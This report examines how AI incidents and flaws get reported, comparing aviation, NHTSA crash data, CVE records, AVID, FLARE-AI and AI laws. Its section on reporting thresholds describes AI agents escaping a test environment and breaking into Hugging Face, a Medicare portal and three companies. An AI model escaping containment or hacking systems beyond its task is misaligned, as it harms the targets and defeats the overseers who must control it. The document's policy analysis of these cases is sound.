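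The protection has several drawbacks. Since NASA destroys the originals, a researcher with a new question can't recover a detail that an analyst removed. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so a public narrative is one person's account. Only selected reports reach the database in full, and reporting is voluntary, so a count of narratives about a problem doesn't show how often it happens. The work also takes a lot of staff time. If two analysts each spent just five minutes on every report, the first reading alone would have taken nearly 17,700 hours in 2023, or about ten people's full-time work.

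In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) proposes a similar de-identified channel for AI, so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures in detail without fear of reprisal. Parts of the aviation model would transfer well, especially a neutral operator, expert readers and the telephone call, but other parts would be harder to copy.

An AI engineer's report is harder to anonymize than a pilot's. Many thousands of pilots could have misread a chart, but perhaps only six people saw a strange result in the training of a very large model, and only a handful of companies could have trained it. Removing Anthropic's name from a report of the visa applications its model submitted would do little to hide which company was involved. The FAA could also offer pilots an incentive to report because it controls their certificates. AI engineers usually have no licence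 to lose and are more likely to fear for their jobs, and a safety agency can't overrule an employer's decision to fire someone unless the law gives it that power.

AI incident reports can also require more private information about the people harmed. The FAA's waiver does not cover accidents, and a typical ASRS report describes something that nearly went wrong, so it seldom needs an injured person's medical history. A report about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager, however, is hard to understand without some of what the teenager wrote.

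### Crash reports without the narrative

The US rules for crashes involving automated vehicles have nearly the opposite result. The public can see most of the fields, and the company can ask to keep the narrative secret.

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, first ordered companies to report crashes involving driving automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash that meets certain criteria if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. It has five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those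 in which someone died, went to hospital or was hit while walking or cycling.

Companies may claim that three parts of a report are confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA decided that nothing else on the form could qualify, because similar facts about crashes are widely available from the police and its own databases. It tells companies to keep their claims narrow and doesn't promise to accept them. But according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the monthly public files leave out whatever a company has *claimed* is confidential. A claim therefore keeps the information out of public view unless the agency later rejects it.

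Tesla accounts for almost all of the missing narratives. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, found that Tesla had withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had withheld essentially none. Tesla files roughly 85% of all such reports, so the public has no access to about 85% of the narratives. Tesla's large share of reports doesn't show that its system is more dangerous, since Electrek believes Tesla's customers also drive the most miles with driver assistance.

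When a company withholds a crash narrative, the remaining fields can mislead readers about the cause. For most of a year, Tesla withheld the narratives for every crash of its automated driving system, while competitors such as Waymo and Zoox published theirs. It then released all 17, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists. In one record from July 2025, the fields list an engaged automated system, a metal fence, a speed of 8 mph and a minor injury. A reader would assume from these that the software drove the car into the fence. According to the narrative, the car had stopped and would not continue, so a remote human operator took control and drove it over a kerb into the fence. A remote operator also crashed a car into a construction barricade in January 2026.

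Most of the other narratives were less embarrassing for Tesla. In six of the 17 crashes, the Tesla was stationary when it was hit, in one case by a city bus and in another by a pedicab. Readers could already infer that these cars were stationary from the recorded speed of 0 mph, but the narratives showed that they were waiting at lights and junctions. Keeping the narratives confidential had therefore hidden evidence in Tesla's favour as well as evidence against it.

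Withholding the narrative also did little to protect the privacy of the people in the crashes. The public records of Tesla's driver-assistance crashes still give the city, month, vehicle, road, speed and time. Electrek converted the times to local time, compared the records with local news and police statements, and checked that no other crash that month fitted. By mid-October it had matched nine fatal crashes to specific events, most of them with a named victim. One match revealed that a driver whose crash police had described as a possible medical episode had been travelling at 104 mph, which no public account had mentioned.

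In these nine cases, the fixed fields were enough to identify the people who died, even without the narrative, whose absence protected the manufacturer. Some families may be grateful to learn that driver assistance was on, and the public has a strong interest in knowing. But an insurer or a hostile stranger could use the same method. Fatal crashes are the easiest to match because newspapers cover them, so the success rate for minor crashes would probably be lower.

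The matches can't explain the crashes. In two of the nine, a Tesla had stopped in a live motorway lane before another vehicle hit it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted why the cars had stopped. The fields give a speed of 0 mph, which could mean that the software braked unnecessarily, the driver fell ill or the car broke down.

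Tesla argues that disclosure would let competitors judge its progress and would harm it financially. That could be true of a sentence about how a sensor works, but it is less convincing for one about a bus scraping a parked car, especially when competitors publish such descriptions of their own crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit group that tests products, accepts that some technical details deserve protection but told NHTSA that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. Companies already bracket the text they want withheld, so they could bracket only the technical details and leave the description of the crash public.

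NHTSA kept its confidentiality rules in May 2026, replying that federal law binds it and that it had already limited what companies may claim as confidential. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of what companies may withhold. In the same notice it refused to add fields for details such as traffic signal timing, partly because a company can put anything relevant in the narrative. That is a reasonable way to keep the form short, but it puts the extra detail in one of the few parts of the report that a company can withhold from everyone except the regulator.

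### Giving readers different amounts of detail

NHTSA can read every narrative. In one analysis, it used the narratives and the coded fields to classify 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. State governments have only the same access as the public, even though they license drivers and manage roads. NHTSA says it can't give them the withheld text.

Frase and Dixon call this kind of arrangement *compartmented access*, and more than two levels are possible. For the pharmacy incident, a database could divide the material like this:

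| Reader | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| The public | Region, quarter, type of harm and a short edited summary |
| Other pharmacies and chatbot developers | A prompt warning that the chatbot can confuse tablet strengths |
| Approved researchers | The narrative without identifying details, under an agreement not to identify anyone |
| Investigators | The full report, the chat log and a way to contact the customer |

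Separate versions suit the four kinds of exposure better than a single public version, because each leaves out only what its readers don't need. Designers could most easily forget the warning, but neither a quarterly total nor a research file would have reached TWA's pilots in the six weeks before their crash.

Tiered access has its own weaknesses. All the sensitive material is still in one place, where a thief or a careless employee could expose it. Someone also has to decide who counts as an approved researcher, and a journalist doing what Electrek did might not qualify. Outsiders could miss new kinds of failure unless the published summaries keep unusual details.

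Frequent updates can also undo the blurring. Suppose the public page shows 14 incidents for a region and industry one week and 15 the next, and a local paper reported one chatbot accident in between. A reader can guess that the new record is that accident and look up its type of harm, even though the page dates incidents only by quarter. Releasing new records in quarterly batches would prevent this, but the public would get the information later.

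### When a candid report becomes evidence

McGregor argues that fear of lawsuits makes companies reluctant to write explanations down. Restricting access to reports doesn't remove that fear, because a court can order a company to hand over a document that isn't public. A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that such a record would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

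NHTSA estimates that a company spends two hours on each crash report, including an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes of a lawyer's. The lawyer's involvement is one sign of companies' caution, though some of that time goes to ordinary checking. A lawyer may also change "the software failed to see the barrier" to "the vehicle made contact with the barrier", which is accurate but gives an engineer much less information.

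Fixed fields can also create legal risk. On the OECD's form, ticking the option that the system caused the incident could be more damaging in court than a paragraph explaining that two systems and a tired pharmacist each played a part. If cautious companies all chose the safer "contributed", an analyst would find very few incidents recorded as caused by an AI system.

A company can also reduce its exposure by not learning about crashes. Under NHTSA's order, the duty to report starts when a company receives notice of a crash. Consumer Reports cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance. Ford collected data from its vehicles to evaluate the system, but had not designed its data collection to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when investigators called. The rule gives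 a company little reason to improve its detection, though nothing in this account suggests that Ford avoided the information on purpose. Consumer Reports wants companies to have a duty to identify and report crashes wherever they have the technical ability to receive the data. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, noting that it already covers information from any source.

Aviation reduced the legal risk for individuals by waiving some penalties and destroying the original reports, which leaves little for a court to demand. An AI company can't destroy its own records, because investigators need the logs. New US federal guidance on incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI also calls for developers to preserve evidence and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. Proposed legal safe harbours would instead limit how others may use a report against the company that filed it.

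Turri suggests a mandatory government repository of first-hand reports that officials can investigate, as well as the de-identified channel for engineers. The two would need separate rules, since investigators have to know who was involved and the channel depends on keeping that hidden. The company would file its report and keep its logs. An engineer who thought the report left something out could tell the neutral operator, whose analyst could call back with questions before deleting the engineer's name.

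## Formats for disclosing AI vulnerabilities and flaws

Someone who finds a phrase that makes a pharmacy chatbot drop its dosage limits has to tell the company the exact phrase, but publishing it would also reveal it to attackers. Software security handles this problem through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports the weakness privately, the supplier gets time to fix it, and the details become public afterwards. Over about three decades, security specialists have also settled on a standard format for recording a weakness, and designers of AI formats have borrowed heavily from it.

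### What a software vulnerability record contains

The record comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international effort to give each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. Suppose version 4.2 of a photo viewer crashes when it opens a file with a very long title, and the supplier repairs this in version 4.3. The record might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the photo viewer | Kind of answer | Required by the format |
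|---|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | "CVE-2026-" and a serial number | Fixed pattern | Yes |
| Product and version | Photo viewer, versions up to 4.2 | Names and version ranges | Yes |
| Description | A sentence or two about the crash | Prose | Yes |
| References | A link to the supplier's notice | Web addresses | Yes |
| Weakness type | CWE-20, improper input validation | Choice from a shared catalogue | No |
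| Severity score | 3.3 out of 10 | Calculated from multiple-choice answers | No |

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE identifiers and write the records. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to do this, and that authority is often the supplier. Companies therefore write many of the records about flaws in their own products. If a supplier has no authority of its own, the non-profit organisation MITRE can do the work as a last resort.

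The weakness type comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that programmers make. The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1, which is still widely used, has eight multiple-choice questions. Four concern how easy an attack is, three concern damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one concerns whether the damage spreads to other components. Each answer has a numerical value. If the damage doesn't spread, the calculation is:

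impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

C, I and A are the values for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The crash affects only availability, and only slightly (0.22), so its impact is 1.41. Someone has to open the file on their own computer, which gives an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83. Their sum rounds up to 3.3. A weakness that affects none of the three properties scores zero, however easy it is to trigger.

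The description often contains the facts needed for these answers. *From Description to Score* (2025) tests whether language models can choose the CVSS answers from the description alone. The researchers withheld the identifiers so that a model could not use them to look up or recall the published score.

### More than 100,000 records in a year

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports another count of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for vulnerabilities with AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, but if that share has held steady while the total doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too.

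The US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, adds severity scores and product lists to CVE records, a process called *enrichment*. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. On 15 April 2026, it therefore stopped trying to enrich every record (NIST, 2026). It now prioritizes certain groups, including vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited and those in critical software. Other records still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate enrichment. It moved unenriched records published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record.

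At its 2025 pace, NIST could enrich only about four in ten of this year's records. In August it asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, set out a framework for improving CVE data quality (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

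As vulnerability reports have surged, identifiers and prose descriptions have held up better than the fields people use for sorting. A security team that filters by product or score could miss a record where those fields are blank. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. That second score worked a little like a second coder's label, and without it many readers have only the supplier's assessment of how serious its own mistake is.

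More complete scores would solve only part of the problem. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to consider exploitation, how exposed their systems are and the effect on their business. The last two depend on each team's own organisation, so no central record can contain them.

The CVE Program has also designed a six-month pilot for leading AI companies that find vulnerabilities in other suppliers' software. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires these companies to supply reproducible evidence, choose a weakness type, give the most usable version information they can, and have a person validate each finding. The weakness type is optional in the basic format, but it makes sense to require more from companies that could submit thousands of records.

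### Where AI flaws strain the format

The CVE format suits ordinary software because every copy of a given version contains the same code. An administrator can compare the record with a list of installed programs, find the vulnerable copies and replace them with a fixed version. Two people who use the same CVE identifier can also be confident that they mean the same weakness.

Suppose a researcher shows an AI model a medicine label marked "50 micrograms" and asks for the dose, repeating the test 1,000 times. In 30 of the answers (3%), the model writes "50 milligrams", which is a thousand times too much. The test involves no attack and no patient.

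The developer may struggle to reproduce the error. If each run is independent and has a 3% chance of giving the wrong unit, the chance that ten runs all give the right one is 0.97^10, or about 74%. The developer would need 99 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error. For the same reason, ten correct answers after an attempted fix would be weak evidence that it had worked. Someone used to ordinary software might try the prompt a few times and close the report as impossible to reproduce.

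The version field can also be hard to fill in. A company can change the model behind a website without changing the product's name, so the researcher may have only a date to enter. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 forms for reporting AI problems and found that most collected only the model's name or left further details to open text. Developers said they also needed the version, the user's location and how the user had reached the model, such as through the company's website or another firm's product.

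If several developers' models make the same mistake, it is unclear how many records there should be. Under the CVE rules, authorities are to consider whether problems are "Independently Fixable". Six models from six companies would probably need six fixes, and therefore six records. But if six pharmacy apps all use one faulty model, correcting the model would fix all six, while each app could also add its own check on units, so an authority could reasonably argue for one record or several.

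The line between "affected" and "fixed" may also be unclear, because retraining might reduce the error rate from 3% to 0.3% without eliminating it. This complicates coordinated disclosure, since secrecy normally ends when a patch is ready. Publishing the dosage error early would help patients and give attackers little, but early publication of a phrase that removes the chatbot's limits could do harm, and the patch for it might never be complete. Different waiting periods for these two kinds of flaw would be sensible.

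The most basic difficulty is that a wrong unit may not count as a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, conditions without a security impact should not count, although authorities should normally agree if a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability. A scorer who sees no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability must give the error a CVSS score of zero. One who treats a false answer as damage to integrity would give it 4.3 or 6.5, depending on whether the damage is "low" or "high". The 3% does not affect any of these scores, because the formula does not include how often a failure happens.

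The line between safety and security also depends on what the company has promised. In his slides for NIST, McGregor argues that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails. He counts it as a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. The same answer could therefore be a security incident for one company but not for another.

Companies differ on which AI vulnerabilities their disclosure policies cover. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from suppliers' policies. About 41% concerned models, 36% concerned features such as content generation, and 23% concerned the surrounding systems. The policies consistently covered some kinds of model vulnerability and often excluded others. They treated feature vulnerabilities even less consistently.

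CVE records are still useful for some AI problems. The format fits an access-control bug in a chatbot's website well, though not an error like the wrong dosage unit. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, identify 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and find most of them fundamentally different from traditional software flaws. But according to CVE Board minutes (2025), a working group of the CVE Program found that most issues arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves. These findings could both be right, since the first is about kinds of weakness and the second is about where problems usually occur. The working group had drafted a playbook on when an AI problem should get a CVE identifier.

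### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, was designed to hold problems of both kinds. It separates a *vulnerability* from the reports that give evidence for it, much as the AIID separates incidents from reports. In one example, a record of gender bias in a model has two reports, each based on measurements in a different context with different data.

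AVID's *Auxiliary Classes*, part of its older documentation, describes seven groups of fields. The dosage error could fill them like this:

| Group | What it holds | Entry for the dosage error |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A general account in prose | The model sometimes changes micrograms to milligrams |
| Problem type | The record's class, the type of evidence and further details | A language-model evaluation, with details in prose |
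| Affects | Developer, deployer, and the dataset, model or system | The developer's name and the model's name |
| Metrics | Test results and any rule for judging them | 3% wrong units, above a chosen limit of 1% |
| References | Links, screenshots or free text | The test prompts and answers |
| Impact | Categories from AVID's taxonomy | Probably "performance" |
| Credit | Who found the problem | The researcher |

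The metrics are the biggest improvement on a CVE record, because the researcher can store the 3% as a number, together with the rule for deciding whether it is too high. AVID also grades the evidence. Its *Base Classes* lists four types of report, from an "issue", based on one or a few examples, up to quantitative "measurements" and "detections". A patient's screenshot of one wrong answer would be an issue, while the 1,000 runs would rank higher. The main weakness is that an affected model has a name and a type but no separate version field in this documentation, so the researcher would have to put the version or date somewhere else.

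AVID has since added 277 reports and narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI and the software around it, according to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, an undated post about its 2026 rebuild. Many of the new reports came from existing CVE records and automated tests, so the total is a poor measure of how many people choose to report to AVID.

Like the AIID, AVID now accepts several taxonomies, so a security team can use CVSS scores while a policy team uses its regulatory categories. AVID has paused new vulnerability records because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability, so every new submission remains a report. This avoids settling on a definition too early, but if two researchers find the dosage error separately, no new vulnerability record will connect their reports.

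Almost all of AVID's early submitters found the long form a nuisance. The database now offers a tool that drafts a report from the information at a given web address. This should save time, but a draft based on a news article will lack any technical details the article left out. Test software can supply more of these details, and garak's *report (AVID)* explains how garak, a program for testing language models, can export its results in AVID's format.

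### MITRE ATLAS and its incident-sharing scheme

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the ways attackers target AI systems and the defences against them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes MITRE's expansion of the catalogue in May 2026. Since 2024, ATLAS has also had a scheme for sharing incidents. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing the data to a group of trusted contributors. Submitting an incident also puts an organisation forward for membership of that group, which gives it a reason to report.

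According to SecurityWeek, the scheme uses STIX, an existing format for exchanging information about cyber threats. STIX represents an event as a set of linked objects, such as an attacker, a technique, a target and a countermeasure, so analysts can find every incident that involved the same technique without reading each description. The dosage error has no attacker or technique, so most of these objects would be missing. The scheme is also for incidents, and the error hasn't harmed anyone yet.

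MITRE's Christina Liaghati said at the launch that the form deliberately had few required fields, to make sharing easier (IT Brew, *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). When Longpre and colleagues examined it in July 2025, however, 15 of its 53 fields were required. It had the most fields of the 12 forms, and only CISA's form had more required fields.

The survey found no way for the scheme's reports to become public, so outsiders can't easily judge how many organisations submit incidents or how often members learn something useful. The secrecy may be necessary to persuade a bank to describe a successful attack, but it limits what researchers looking for new failures can learn from the scheme.

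### The AI flaw report

A *flaw report* avoids the argument over what counts as a vulnerability by using a broader word. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. Longpre and colleagues define it as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if the policy is only implicit. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes a similar phrase but covers only *security* policies, so the dosage error fits Longpre and colleagues' definition but not the CVE Program's.

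In 2025, 34 authors proposed a standard flaw report in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to a summary by two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, it contains:

- the AI system concerned
- timestamps
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient set priorities
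- for flaws in a model's output, statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad result.

Software fills in some of these fields on submission, and others are optional. The authors also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to everyone affected and set how long sensitive flaws stay secret. A flaw in one model often exists in others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

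FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, turned much of the proposal into a working website. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and encountered the same disagreement found in incident reporting. People who receive reports wanted categories they could sort automatically, while people who write them wanted room to describe problems that fit no category. The designers mostly combined the two, providing both a menu and a text box for questions such as who was affected.

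The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. The answers to the first two determine which later questions appear. The form requires six items: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. A reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics about it and a session identifier that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs.

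Feedback from the experts led to several changes. The designers added "unknown" to the choices of model, since reporters had been forced to pick a wrong one. They split severity into harm to an individual and harm to society, because subtle misinformation might barely affect one person and still matter across millions of conversations. They also moved the impact categories ahead of the detailed description, to guide what people write. This order may well produce clearer reports, but someone who has just ticked "physical harm" might describe the parts of the event that match and leave out an odd detail. The opposite order might work better for a database meant to find new kinds of failure.

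A free-text box can be dangerous in reports about child sexual abuse material, because evidence of the flaw may be illegal to possess or send. Some of the experts suggested accepting only fixed fields that name the model and flag the risk. FLARE-AI stops these reports at the first stage and directs people to the proper authorities.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the FLARE-AI website as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. Anyone can also download a report and send it themselves. The designers estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, so FLARE-AI could save reporters a lot of time. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

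### The dosage error in two formats

FLARE-AI can convert its reports into formats that other organisations use, including CVE-compatible fields. The table compares which details of the dosage error a CVE-style record and a full flaw report would keep, assuming an authority agreed to issue an identifier for the error.

| Information | CVE-style record | Flaw report |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Prose description | Prose description |
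| Which system | Product name, with a date if there is no version number | Model, version if known, and a session identifier |
| How often | Only if the writer puts it in the prose | 30 of 1,000 runs, in the statistics |
| How to reproduce it | Usually through a linked reference | The label, the prompt and the number of runs |
| Kind of problem | A software weakness type, with no obvious match | A flaw type and a possible physical harm |
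| How serious | 0, 4.3 or 6.5, depending on the scorer | Separate ratings for individuals and society |
| Whether anyone was hurt | No dedicated field | "No" to the first question |
| Other affected models | Probably separate records | Several systems in one report |
| Shared name for the flaw | One CVE identifier | An identifier for this report only |

The CVE record can preserve nearly everything if its author writes a good description. But the 3% figure would appear only in that description, where nobody could use it to sort or compare flaws. A careless conversion might drop both the figure and the number of runs, and a developer who tried the prompt ten times without triggering the flaw would then have no reason to keep trying.

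The flaw report's percentage is easier to use but also easier to misread. With 30 errors in 1,000 runs, the true rate for this prompt is probably between about 2% and 4%. That range applies only to this prompt. The rate might have been 40% if the researcher had picked only the labels that confuse the model most, or 0.1% with a random sample of labels. Readers can compare two flaws by their percentages only if the researchers also explain how they chose the prompts.

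The percentage also needs to be read alongside the number of requests. At 3%, 20,000 such requests a day would produce about 600 wrong units, and 20 requests a day would produce fewer than one. A developer's reply to a flaw report should therefore include an estimate of how often people make that kind of request.

The strongest argument for the older system, shown in the last row of the table, is that CVE assigns an identifier to each weakness, so ten people who find the same bug can all refer to one number. In FLARE-AI they would create ten identifiers, because each report gets its own. Software could group reports with similar wording, as some of the security researchers suggested, but someone would still have to decide whether a dosage error in one model is the same flaw as a dosage error in another.

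## What laws and government channels ask reporters to write

FLARE-AI and the AI Vulnerability Database accept almost any flaw that a finder thinks is worth describing. A law can compel a company to report an event, but only if the event meets the law's definition of an incident. The definition works like a yes-or-no question that comes before the written description. If the company answers no, it doesn't write a description, and the regulator may have no record of the event. The OECD's form lets a reporter with an odd case tick "other" and explain it, but the main AI reporting laws have no such option.

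### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test without enough safeguards. Its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

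California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, although it is unclear whether it had to.

Companies have also been slow to disclose other break-ins. Fischer and Presta report that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

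### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of "frontier" models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The table compares them with what happened at Hugging Face.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, resulting in death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
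| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No sign of harm on the law's scale, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The closest match, but an agent can leave a test environment without deceiving its developer |

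Two of the four kinds depend on whether somebody was injured. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's network and a patient had been injured, OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control. Engineers could learn much the same from either break-in, but the state could count on a report only if someone was hurt.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition. It covered autonomous action by a model that a user hadn't requested and critical failures of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording fits the break-in much better, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers the narrower law a mistake. In August, OpenAI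 asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

When an event does qualify, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 lists four things that the state's reporting channel must collect:

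- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model
- "a short and plain statement" describing what happened.

The last item is the narrative, and the statute doesn't require it to cover the cause, the sequence of events or the safeguards that failed. A company could meet the statutory minimum with a few sentences, even for a complicated failure, though the office could ask for more.

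SB 53 allows a developer that learns more to file an amended report but doesn't require it. When Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity incidents a second time, it revised both their number and their apparent cause, so a company's first account can be badly wrong even if it is honest. Unless the company sends a correction, the state's record stays wrong.

The public will see very little of this, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. Fischer and Presta find that no break-in so far has clearly met the threshold for a critical safety incident. The first summary could therefore accurately list no such incidents, even if AI agents hacked several organisations that year.

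### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both set a 72-hour reporting deadline and use essentially California's definition, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not meet their thresholds either.

New York's legislature first passed a different definition of an incident, tied to the risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. That version required reports to give the date, the reasons the event qualified as an incident and, as in California, a short and plain statement describing it. The state dropped this definition when it amended the law, so a company can apply one test in both states.

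New York's 72-hour deadline may not always produce an earlier report than California's 15-day one. The New York governor's office said the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident occurred, while California's 15 days start when the developer discovers it. A company that finds something strange on 1 March and spends three weeks deciding whether it qualifies as an incident could meet New York's deadline on 25 March, nine days after California's had passed. New York's new oversight office is to publish annual reports, but they need not include companies' own accounts of incidents.

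Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise how New York's law decides whose incidents count. The law defines frontier models by the computing power and money used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that autonomy, the tools a system can use and the setting in which it works would be better measures of risk. For example, researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers of open models often can't see such incidents, because anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover all the companies that supply and deploy a system.

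### Two sets of rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act separates high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from the most capable general-purpose models. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident" to a national authority. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
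- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, a death within ten days and most other incidents within 15 days. These are maximum times. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one or, for a death, as soon as it suspects a link.

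The article leaves the choice of report fields to the European Commission, which published a draft template and guidance for comment in September 2025. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For AI incidents, this last requirement may matter more than any field, because retraining a model could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

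Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, many harmful events would fall outside Article 73. The pharmacy chain's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk unless it was a medical device. If it was one, the EU's medical device rules would govern most of the reporting, and Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

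Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, explains how to meet this requirement. OpenAI has signed it.

Under the Code, the first report covers the incident's start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the model, the chain of events, evidence of the model's involvement, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. Dates and the model's name can go in fixed fields, but the chain of events needs a narrative. In the pharmacy case, that narrative would have to connect the half-strength tablet to the chatbot's failure to mention tablet strengths.

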